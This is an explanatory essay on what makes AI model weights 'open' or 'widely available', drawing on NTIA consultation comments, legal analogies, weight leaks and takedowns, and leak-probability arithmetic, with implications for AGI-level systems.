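# Whether a publicly downloadable AI model counts as open, and how the answer applies to an AGI-level system

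## What model weights are and the ways a model can be released

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model outputs. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Gillin reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026) that Hugging Face, a website where developers post their models, hosts more than 3 million models. People call open-weight models "open", and often "open source", but don't agree on what either term requires.

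People can have the facts about a model's release right and still disagree about whether the model is open, because they use the word differently. Suppose a developer posts a model's weights on a public page on a Friday, forty people download them over the weekend, and the developer takes the page down on Monday. One person says the model is open because anyone could have downloaded the weights and forty people still have a copy. Another says it isn't, because newcomers can no longer get the weights from that page. A third asks what the licence allowed, or whether the developer disclosed the training data.

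For a weak model, the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. It becomes more serious if the forty copies are of an AGI-level system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a hypothetical AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though researchers dispute the exact threshold.

### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, gave a careful account of weights in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). A model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output, and the weights are the numerical parameters that shape the output. In symbols:

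output = f(input; W)

Here W is the full set of weights, and f is the model's architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations that combines the weights with the input. During training, the developer runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts W so that the outputs better meet some objective. After training, W is a very long list of numbers in a file.

A language model is run by a program called the inference code. The program splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens and converts each into a list of numbers. It combines these numbers with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Meta made both the inference code and the weights available when it released its LLaMa model in February 2023 (Young, *What's the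 difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, 2026). The calculation doesn't use the training data, so a developer can release a working model while keeping the data private.

The files range in size from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, according to Gillin. The largest is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), or about four and a half bits per parameter. Hedlin writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device. A copy of the file works exactly as well as the original, whatever its size.

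Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of new examples. It changes the weights slightly, from W to W + ΔW. NTIA gives the example of a user who trains a model on text from a language or culture that the original data lacked. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. A user can also modify a model without new data by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), deleting some of them (pruning) or merging several models into one.

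The same technique can remove safeguards. When a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals depend on the weights, which further training can change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, adds that training on ordinary, harmless datasets sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. It also points out that one person who removes a model's safeguards can pass the result to many others. People who lack the skill to alter a model can therefore still obtain an altered one.

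### Six forms of release

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. These options differ in who holds a copy of the weights, who can change the model and whether the developer can withdraw it.

| Form | Who holds a copy | Who can change the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer | Yes |
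| Hosted access | The provider | The provider; customers only through tools it offers | Yes, by switching the service off |
| Restricted sharing | The developer and listed recipients | Recipients, within their contracts | Partly; it must rely on recipients to delete their copies |
| Gated download | The developer and everyone it has approved | Anyone with a copy | Future downloads only |
| Public download | Anyone who has fetched one | Anyone with a copy | Future downloads from its own page only |
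| Release with training code and data | Anyone who has fetched one | Anyone with a copy, who can also study or repeat the training | Future downloads from its own page only |

When a model is kept for internal use, only the developer's staff run it, and outsiders can get a copy only through a leak or theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of weights as of December 2025, but cited research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

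Most people use AI through hosted access, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Users send text to the provider's computers and get text back, while the weights stay with the provider. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through its programming interface, but they keep the altered weights too. The provider can also end access to a model whenever it likes. In September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek retired its flagship, V4-Pro, and began answering every V4-Pro request with a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, as reported in The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. But V4-Pro was also an open-weight model, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had tested it as one. Anyone who had already downloaded it could keep running it, because the retirement affected only DeepSeek's hosted version.

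Restricted sharing is the first release method in which outsiders hold the weights file. NTIA's example is a developer that gives weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public. The researchers can then do anything with the model that their equipment allows, though a contract limits what they may do. The developer knows who received the weights and can cancel the contract and demand deletion, but it cannot delete the files itself.

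A gated download requires users to request access before they can get the model's files. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes two settings. By default, approval is automatic, and any user who shares some personal information gets the model. The model's author can instead choose manual approval and decide case by case. Automatic approval is close to a public download, since nobody decides whether a particular person gets access. Manual approval is closer to restricted sharing with an open application process, and some requests are rejected. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology asked for another chance after a rejected request for SAM 3 or SAM 3.1, models posted on Facebook's Hugging Face account. Under either setting, the author can revoke a user's access at any time, which blocks further downloads but doesn't delete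 files the user already has.

With public download, users can get the weights without requesting access. Hedlin lists four Chinese models among the most capable now available this way: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. These models are recent, but developers revise them quickly. By October, DeepSeek had a newer version of V4.1-Flash, labelled 1017, which Brand and Lambert covered in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026).

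Once weights are public, the developer is no longer the only possible host. Soon after Moonshot posted Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers selling access to it through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. If Moonshot shut down its service, the others could continue. Moonshot also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues stress that this kind of limit prevents a developer from spotting patterns of abuse or tracing a harmful act to its source. Flaws are also harder to fix after release, because a host can correct its own service for every customer at once, but a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it.

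The sources agree that a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them. NTIA notes that a site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page, but people who already have the weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent instead of depending on such a page. BitTorrent users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, also treats release as irreversible. Tse and colleagues contrast this with keeping a model closed, which leaves the developer free to open it at any later date.

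Some developers therefore release models in stages. According to NTIA, each stage leaves time for research and for problems to appear before access widens. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cybersecurity skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and posted them in late August 2026. A smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, first appeared on OpenRouter and elsewhere as a hosted model named Ox Alpha. Z.ai later confirmed what it was and published the weights. What a developer learns from a stage like this is most useful before it publishes the weights, while it can still decide not to.

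The fullest form of release includes the training code and data along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released it this way. Adding the code and data does little to change who controls the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can already alter and keep a copy. It does let outsiders look for flaws in the data and, with enough computing power, repeat the training to check the developer's account of it. Few developers release this much. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the main definition of open-source AI.

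The biggest change in how a developer controls its model comes between hosted access and restricted sharing. Up to that point, the developer enforces its rules by controlling the machine that runs the model. After it, the developer relies on contracts and licences, which work only if recipients obey them or a court makes them do so. With public download, the developer may not even know who the recipients are.

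### Three meanings of "open"

A model can be called open because the public can get its weights (availability), because the public may lawfully use, change and share it (permission), or because the public can find out how the developer made it (transparency). Open-source software is usually open in all three senses, because publishing source code under a standard open-source licence provides them all at once. An AI model can more easily be open in one sense but not another, because its developer can release some parts and withhold the rest. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists these parts as several kinds of code, documentation, datasets and the weights themselves.

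Anyone can download the three current Chinese models described here, but their licences differ in what they permit. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence that lets people run and modify the model. GLM-5.3 has similar terms, except for one clause that applies above 10 billion dollars, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Kimi K3 has its own licence, under which a company that sells access to models and has group revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". Others are less careful with such labels. When a contributor to Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source", the results included some that did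 not belong.

A developer can also be transparent about a closed model by publishing detailed documentation of its design, intended uses and test results, as NTIA points out. Someone who wants to know how a model was made might learn more from this documentation than from weights released without any.

This explains why the sources seem to conflict. Tse and colleagues write that releasing weights alone is enough for an "open release", while the Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, warns that public availability does not necessarily amount to meaningful openness. Tse and colleagues use availability as their test because they are concerned with risk, and for risk it matters whether strangers hold a working copy that nobody can recall. The Open Source Initiative is concerned with the freedom to study a model and build on it, for which a download is necessary but not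 enough. Each test suits its purpose. The mistake is to show that a model is open in one sense and then claim the benefits or dangers of another. Whether a developer should release a given model depends on what the model can do and who might use it, not on which of the three senses of openness it would meet.

In the case of the forty downloads, transparency depends on what the developer published about the training, and taking down the page does not erase what people have already read or saved. Permission depends on the licence. The MIT licence would allow the forty to post the weights again on Tuesday, while a licence that forbade redistribution would make this unlawful, although they would still be able to do it. Availability is harder to judge, because the public could get the model over the weekend, but from Monday a newcomer has to find one of the forty who is willing to share it.

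## The argument that any public download makes a model open, however few people download it

In February 2024, NTIA asked the public whether the number of people who hold a model's weights should decide if the weights are "widely available". Question 1(c) of its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, suggested three levels at which the government might presume that they are: 10,000 entities, 1 million entities and "open publication". The first two levels count recipients, but open publication depends on who may download a copy, so a developer can meet it before anyone has done so. People who think a publicly downloadable model is open after only forty downloads are applying the open publication standard rather than either number.

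### The executive order behind the question

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, in October 2023. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and to report on their risks, their benefits and suitable policies. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

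NTIA said that neither "widely available" nor "openness" had a clear or agreed definition. It gave public posting online as an example of wide availability. NTIA (2024) called the models "open-weight" when it announced the consultation.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that some of the order's tasks closely resemble those in a 2026 order, number 14409. The consultation is still useful because companies, think tanks and trade groups had to define terms they normally use loosely.

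### The answers to question 1(c)

NTIA received 332 comments. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, rejected counting outright. Writing for it, Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, advised NTIA to disregard both the number of downloads and the number of sites offering the file. Castro proposed borrowing a test from the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. American charities must give copies of certain tax documents to people who ask, unless they have already made the documents "widely available". In Castro's summary, an organisation does that when it:

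1. tells users that the document is available and how to download it;
2. provides the document in a format that allows exact reproduction of the original;
3. lets any user access it without a fee and without special hardware or software.

The tax rule doesn't need a recipient count because it is meant to spare a charity from answering requests one at a time, and a public page does that however many people visit it.

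Most of the test carries over to weights easily, but the condition about special hardware does not. Anyone with enough disk space can download Kimi K3, but running a model of that size takes equipment that few people own. A strict reading of the condition would mean that the largest downloadable models are not widely available. Castro instead counts a model as widely available if its developer posts it on its own website or in a public repository on a site such as Hugging Face, so Castro's version of the test depends on whether people can get the file, not whether they can use it.

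Castro also considered gated downloads. They count as widely available if the site approves requests automatically, but not if the developer reviews requests and can choose which to grant.

Hugging Face asked NTIA to consider the breadth of access, "not just scale". Breadth here means variety among the people with access, especially the inclusion of independent outsiders well placed to find a model's flaws. A gated release with few recipients can still be broad if an independent organisation grants access to well-justified projects. This is a sensible account of good access, but it doesn't establish whether the public can get a model. A list of 200 carefully chosen researchers could be broad and still exclude nearly everyone. In response to question 1(c), Hugging Face described the ways weights are shared, from private transfers to torrents, but gave no number.

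GitHub (2024), which runs the largest site for sharing software code, disagreed most sharply with the argument. It calls weights "available" when someone has shared them publicly and developers can access them directly. Whether they are *widely* available is a separate question, because most things posted online remain obscure until people discover and share them. GitHub doubted that any single metric could settle that question, and suggested looking at how many software projects depend on a model, how much people discuss and link to it on social media, and whether popular applications include it. By these measures, the model with forty downloads is available but probably not widely available.

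SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, also declined to pick a level in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024). It wanted a risk-based approach in which the degree of openness is one factor among several. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) saw no decisive definition of open or closed and preferred to ask how much risk a more open system adds.

Some of this reluctance comes from how NTIA phrased the question. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) separates four parts of any regulatory threshold: the regulator's concern, the metric that stands in for it, the value that triggers action, and the action. Question 1(c) offered a metric (entities) and some values (10,000 or 1 million), but no concern or action. The number of holders helps estimate how much good or harm a model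 is doing this year. But to know whether it can still keep the model from a particular group, the government needs to know whether anyone who asks will get a copy.

Counting also has practical problems. A developer can count downloads from its own page but not the copies people make afterwards. A model might pass 10,000 holders weeks after its release, when it is too late to reconsider the decision to release it. A developer that wanted to avoid the "open" label could close the download page at 9,999.

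Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, came closest to endorsing the argument. Writing for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours new technology, they suggested that for descriptive purposes a model is "open" if its developer has publicly posted the weights in at least one freely accessible repository. They set no minimum number of visitors. But they thought the label should have little or no legal effect, because they thought the risks of AI come mainly from how people use it. So someone can accept the classification and still deny that any regulation should follow from it.

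The definition in NTIA's July 2024 report also sets no minimum number of downloads. It covers dual-use foundation models whose weights "have been released openly to the public", whether by internet download or "through other mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to include a BitTorrent release such as Mistral's. The report uses "open foundation model" as another name for such a model, so for NTIA's purposes a public release made a model open.

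### The argument in numbered premises

Assembled from these comments, the argument runs as follows:

1. The weights are on a page that any member of the public can find and use without individual approval, so there is no limit on who may become a recipient.
2. Every download is a perfect copy.
3. Every holder can copy the file again and pass it on without the developer's help.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
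5. A model is widely available once any member of the public can get a complete copy that nobody can take back.
6. Therefore the model is widely available, whether forty people have downloaded it or forty million.

Taking down a model's page can still make the model harder to get, even though nobody can recall the existing copies, which may last indefinitely. Hugging Face says that a platform can add warnings to a model, restrict who can download it or remove it, and that these steps can drastically reduce its availability. Casual users give up after a takedown, though a determined person may still find a copy on a file-sharing network. Withers (2024) adds in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that the effect of any particular set of weights fades as developers release better models.

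When a developer shares a model with a restricted group under a contract alone, recipients can still copy it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A public download differs because anyone may become a recipient. The argument fails without this premise, even if its other premises are true.

The premises about copying, by contrast, explain why the model might stay available after its download page is gone. This requires at least one copy outside the developer's control. Suppose nobody downloads the model over the weekend and the developer removes it on Monday. The public could have had it, but now no outsider does. If one person had downloaded it, that person would have a copy the developer couldn't retrieve. The argument is right that the developer has lost control whether there are forty copies or forty million, but at least one outsider must have downloaded the model.

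Even one copy doesn't guarantee that the public can still get the model, because the forty downloaders might all keep their files to themselves or delete them. The model was widely available over the weekend, and on Monday the developer can no longer ensure that it stays unavailable. Someone assessing a security risk may reasonably treat this as equivalent to permanent availability, even though a person who wants to use the model on Monday may be unable to get it.

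Most of the disagreement is over the definition in the fifth premise. GitHub could accept every factual claim about copying and still reject the conclusion, because it takes "widely" to describe how far a model has spread. That is closer to ordinary English, since few people would call an unread pamphlet widely available because the printer left a stack by the door. But GitHub's measure works poorly for deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows beforehand which models will spread widely. Under that measure, a model's status could also change months after release because of a stranger's popular post. And obscurity offers little protection against people who are looking for something. GitHub itself warns in its comment against relying on "security through obscurity" to prevent malicious use.

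### What the argument shows about "open-weight" and "open source"

The argument supports calling a model "widely available" in NTIA's sense, and also "open-weight", because both terms depend only on whether the public can download the weights.

The argument does not show that a downloadable model is "open source", because none of its premises is about the licence, the training data or the code. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *NTIA's Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explains that a model with published weights may not be open source, because some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses, whereas an open-source software licence allows unrestricted use and modification. GitHub reserves "open source" for models that meet the Open Source Initiative's standard, which includes permission to use the model for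 any purpose.

"Open" is the term most likely to cause confusion. Castro defines it more strictly than "widely available". Anyone may use, distribute, customise or improve an open model, for any purpose and at no cost. A model whose licence allows only non-commercial use is "partially open". By these definitions, a model can be widely available without being fully open, and Kimi K3, which has limits on commercial use, is a current example. But the introduction to the same submission uses "open models" as shorthand for all models with widely available weights. Ordinary debate is likely to mix the two meanings as well.

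Meta (2024) told NTIA that openness is a spectrum and that strict definitions were the wrong goal. It said it considers "open" to mean making models and weights publicly available, responsibly, for research and commercial purposes. It also said that it "open sources" its models, under a licence it described as permissive but not unrestricted. A reader who knows that anyone can download Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, could come away believing that it is open source without seeing any argument for that.

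Several respondents, including Meta and SIIA, might object that if openness is a spectrum, any yes-or-no test is a mistake. The objection is fair when "open" describes a model overall, since the word covers code, data, documentation and licence terms as well as weights. It is less persuasive against the narrower claim about downloads, because it is usually clear whether a stranger can download the weights today without anyone's approval.

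### Comparisons with patent and copyright law

Other areas of law also use a test of whether the public could obtain something, regardless of how many people did. Under US export law, this test helps determine whether information has been "published". Patent and copyright law offer closer comparisons because courts in those areas have had to decide cases with very few recipients, or none.

An inventor generally can't patent something that an earlier "printed publication" already described. In *In re Hall* (1986), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered a doctoral thesis that the library of Freiburg University in Germany had catalogued and shelved before the relevant date. The court held that a single catalogued thesis in one university library could be accessible enough to count as a publication. The test was whether an interested person making a reasonable effort could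 have found it, so the patent office did not have to show that anyone had read it.

That result depended on findability. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), the same court considered three student theses at Reed College in Oregon. The college had listed them only on cards, which were filed by student name and kept in a shoebox. The court held that the theses were not publicly accessible, because nobody searching by subject would have found them. The ruling partly supports GitHub's point about obscurity. A file at an unlisted web address that nobody could guess is just as hard to find, so the argument's first premise must require that the public can *find* the page. In our example, the forty downloads are evidence that the public can, since they show that strangers did.

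A short display can also count as publication. In *In re Klopfenstein* (2004), the court treated a poster as a printed publication even though researchers had shown it for about three days in total and handed out no copies. Taking the poster down did not undo the disclosure.

Copyright law leads to a similar result. The WIPO Copyright Treaty, adopted in 1996, gives authors control over making their works available so that members of the public can access them at a time and place they choose, and European Union law contains the same right. In *Svensson* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice said it is enough that people could access a work, whether or not they did. The court has also said that a "public" means a fairly large number of people, but this refers to potential recipients. Several American courts, however, have held that offering a file for download does not infringe the right of distribution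 unless someone receives a copy. A single download meets that requirement.

These comparisons support the argument by showing that it is normal for a legal test to consider whether people could get something. But they fail in several ways. Patent law treats the Freiburg thesis as known to everyone in the field, whether or not it actually spread, so that no one can own an idea that others could already have learned. A government worried about misuse of a model needs to know how far the model has actually spread, so it can't rely on the same assumption. Also, a reader of the thesis gets a description and still has to do the work, while someone who downloads weights gets the finished model, provided they have the hardware to run it.

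The case for weights is stronger than *Hall* in one respect, because a library can lend its one copy to only one reader at a time, while a download page can serve many people at once and leave each of them with a permanent copy. The word "widely" is a stretch for a single thesis on a shelf in Freiburg, but it applies much more naturally to a file that anyone with an internet connection can download.

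The copyright comparison has a different weakness. The right exists so that authors can object when someone else offers their work without permission, whereas a developer that posts its own weights is choosing to give up complete control of them. Removing an infringing file also gives the author much of what they wanted, because it ends the unauthorised offer, but removing weights ends only the developer's own offer and doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

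The three legal tests would also differ on the Monday after the takedown. The tax test depends on whether the document is currently available. Once the page is gone, people once again have to request the document, so the reason for the exemption no longer applies. Under patent law, the weekend's disclosure is permanent. Under copyright law, the act of making available began on Friday and ended on Monday. The argument about weights is closest to the patent rule, but under that argument a release is permanent because copies survive, not because of a legal rule.

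None of the three tests concerns permission. The author of a catalogued thesis keeps its copyright, and a pirated film can be available to everyone even if nobody has a licence to copy it.

### Forty downloads and 10,000 copies under contract

Suppose now that a second developer gives its weights to 10,000 organisations. It has approved each of them, and each has signed a contract that forbids passing the weights on. This developer has 250 times as many recipients as the one whose page drew forty downloads. The tests from the consultation classify the two cases very differently:

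| Test | Forty downloads, page still up | 10,000 copies under contract |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold of 10,000 entities | Not widely available | Widely available |
| Castro: can the public find and fetch it? | Widely available | Not widely available |
| NTIA's 2024 definition: released openly to the public? | Widely available | Not widely available |
| GitHub: publicly shared, and has it spread? | Available, probably not widely | Not available, since the sharing isn't public |
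| Hugging Face: how varied are those with access? | Depends on who can find and use it | Depends on who is on the list |

The numerical threshold gives the opposite answer to the argument in both cases, but it is not obviously absurd. Ten thousand organisations could put a model into products used by hundreds of millions of people, while forty hobbyists might do nothing with their copies. The contract case therefore matters more for measuring a model's effect on the economy. Even then, the number of weight-holders can mislead, because a model that nobody outside the company holds can reach millions of people through hosted access, as Chilson and Whitehair note of ChatGPT.

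The number of holders also affects whether the weights will later become public. Suppose that each holder, independently of the others, has a probability p of posting them where anyone can fetch them. With n holders, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the forty downloaders has a 1% chance of reposting the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 87%. Contracts should make each recipient much less likely to share, but even if each of the 10,000 organisations has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of posting the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. These individual probabilities are invented, and real holders influence one another, so the results are only illustrations. They show that giving the weights to many organisations under contract can carry a greater risk of eventual public release than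 putting them on a public page for a short time.

Even so, the two cases differ today because the 10,001st organisation needs the second developer's permission to get the weights, while the forty-first downloader doesn't need anyone's. The contract doesn't explain this difference, because public downloads often come with terms too. Meta required users of its Llama models to accept a licence, and anyone willing to accept it could have the weights. If the second developer began to sign up every applicant automatically, its model would become a public download, even with the contracts. If it kept refusing people but one recipient broke the contract and posted the file, the public could get the weights without the developer ever having agreed to release them.

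## How weights spread and who can run them

The argument depends partly on the claims that every download is a perfect copy, that any holder can pass it on, and that nobody can recall it. Events since 2023 mostly support these claims, at least for models that people want. But the argument leaves out hardware, and someone who downloads Kimi K3 may not own a machine that can run it.

### From one download to many copies

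If one of the forty people who downloaded the model over the weekend decides to share it, the simplest way is to upload the files again. Hugging Face lets users duplicate another account's repository, the online folder that holds a model's files. One user's copy, recorded in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, includes the licence, documentation and 62 files of weights for Moonshot's Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3. Such a copy, called a mirror, stays online after the original page disappears, unless the site removes it too.

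The owner of a mirror could have altered the weights. A user can check by computing the file's hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and comparing it with the original's hash. This works only if someone recorded the original's hash before the page went down.

The downloader could also share the file through BitTorrent by posting a magnet link, a line of text containing the file's hash. Anyone who pastes the link into a BitTorrent program can download the file from other users, and the program then uploads pieces to newcomers. The file remains available as long as the people online have every piece between them. Hugging Face points out that downloaders have to trust the sharer and depend on people keeping the file online, and that the developer can't attach a correction or warning to a torrent already circulating.

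Other people then make the model smaller, mostly by quantization, and many publish the result in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Developers do little of this work. Alibaba's team made 54 of 28,531 GGUF versions of its Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

People also fine-tune the model and publish the result. A model made by modifying another is called a derivative. Many fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small file that encodes the weight change ΔW, which users add to their copy of the original weights W. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

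Mirrors and torrents distribute exact copies of a model's weights, but quantized and fine-tuned versions differ from the original, and nobody can reconstruct the original weights exactly from a quantized version alone. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to check the developer's published test results, but a government worried about misuse can mostly ignore it, since a slightly worse copy can do nearly everything the original could.

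Nothing guarantees that any of this will happen to a particular model. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring survey that about half the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Probably nobody will mirror most of the models with so few downloads. At the other extreme, about seven hours before Kimi K3's release, the page where its weights were due to appear showed 1,821 people waiting for them (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). If a developer posted an AGI-level system and people recognised it as one, demand would surely be more like K3's.

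### What the download figures measure

Hugging Face published a report in August 2026 with figures for the leading families of open-weight models. The table takes its download counts from CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) and its derivative counts from Constellation Research, which quotes the same Hugging Face report. Meta's derivative count is calculated from the statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many.

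| Developer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, up to the August report | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | about 2.045 billion | 151,448 |
| Google | about 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | about 227 million | about 58,000 |

People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year. If Alibaba deleted every Qwen page, more than 150,000 modified versions would remain, nearly all on other people's accounts.

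*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so two billion downloads does not mean two billion recipients. A program that fetches the model each time it runs adds a download with every run, and automated tests and bots inflate the figures further, especially for small models. The count can also understate how widely a model is used, because a company that downloads it once and copies it to thousands of its own machines adds only one download. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the count "a very noisy metric" but still the best one available.

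Counts for the same models can differ widely. Lambert and Brand attribute 942 million downloads to Qwen from November 2023 to March 2026, less than half of what Hugging Face reports for part of 2026 alone, partly because they track only about 1,500 mainstream language models and filter out suspicious spikes in the older data. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports more than 3 billion downloads in six months, whereas CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms. Alibaba also claims over 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure, perhaps because Alibaba includes other sites.

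None of these figures measures how many separate people and organisations hold the weights. This hardly matters for comparing the popularity of Qwen and Llama, because Qwen leads on every count. But a regulator would need that number to apply either of the thresholds in NTIA's consultation, 10,000 and 1 million entities.

### Leaks and torrents, 2023–2024

The best-known leak of a language model began with restricted sharing. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown notices against copies and download tools on sites such as GitHub, but people kept sharing the torrent, so anyone willing to use it could get the model without Meta's approval.

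That September, Mistral AI used the same technology deliberately, posting a magnet link for its first model, Mistral 7B, on Twitter without explanation. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that the model would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. "Undeletable" was roughly accurate, because Mistral could improve later versions but could not withdraw this one. It released Mixtral 8x7B by torrent in December.

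A few weeks later, in January 2024, someone anonymously posted a link on 4chan to the weights of a model that Mistral had not meant to publish. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized version of an older model. In March, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, and announced it with a magnet link on X. Grok-1 and Mixtral were authorised releases, while LLaMA and the older Mistral model were leaks. The distinction has legal consequences, but people who only wanted the weights could get them in much the same way in all four cases.

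The closest real case to the forty downloads came a month later. Microsoft researchers posted a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *winner winner chicken dinner*, users compared compressed versions of the model and thanked the person who had re-uploaded it. Less than two weeks after the release, ethanc8 (2024), in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, listed copies of this and other deleted models from the same team and asked readers to upload any they still had.

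Twenty-two months after Microsoft removed WizardLM-2, at least one provider was still running it. A log from the benchmarking site NC-Bench (2026) records a request to the model on February 15, 2026, and a complete answer about eight seconds later.

This is good evidence that a takedown can fail even when the developer acts within hours. But the model's makers had advertised it as among the most powerful of its kind. When an obscure model disappears and nobody re-uploads it, journalists don't report it, so the known cases overstate how often deleted models survive.

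The takedown still had an effect, because it left people dependent on unofficial copies. ethanc8 had not checked that the listed mirrors matched the originals and advised readers to use them with caution. Microsoft also kept control of whatever it had not yet posted. One user in the thread hoped the researchers would return with a 70-billion-parameter version, which was missing from the first release and so could not be re-uploaded by others.

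The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, cited the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as precedents in its response to NTIA, *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). The response calls releasing weights "an irreversible action". Every outside copy could still disappear, but the developer cannot make that happen or confirm that it has.

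### When the number of holders matters

Under restricted sharing the recipient count matters much more than it does for a public download, because each recipient is another possible source of a leak. If n holders each leak the weights independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the comparison of forty downloads with 10,000 contracts. With p = 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the results are:

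| Approved holders (n) | Expected number of leaks (np) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the result depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of leaks. Cutting each holder's leak probability to a tenth therefore reduces the risk about as much as cutting the number of holders to a tenth. A developer that shares weights with 10,000 organisations would need each one to have a leak probability of about 1 in 200,000 to match the 5% risk from sharing with fifty ordinary ones.

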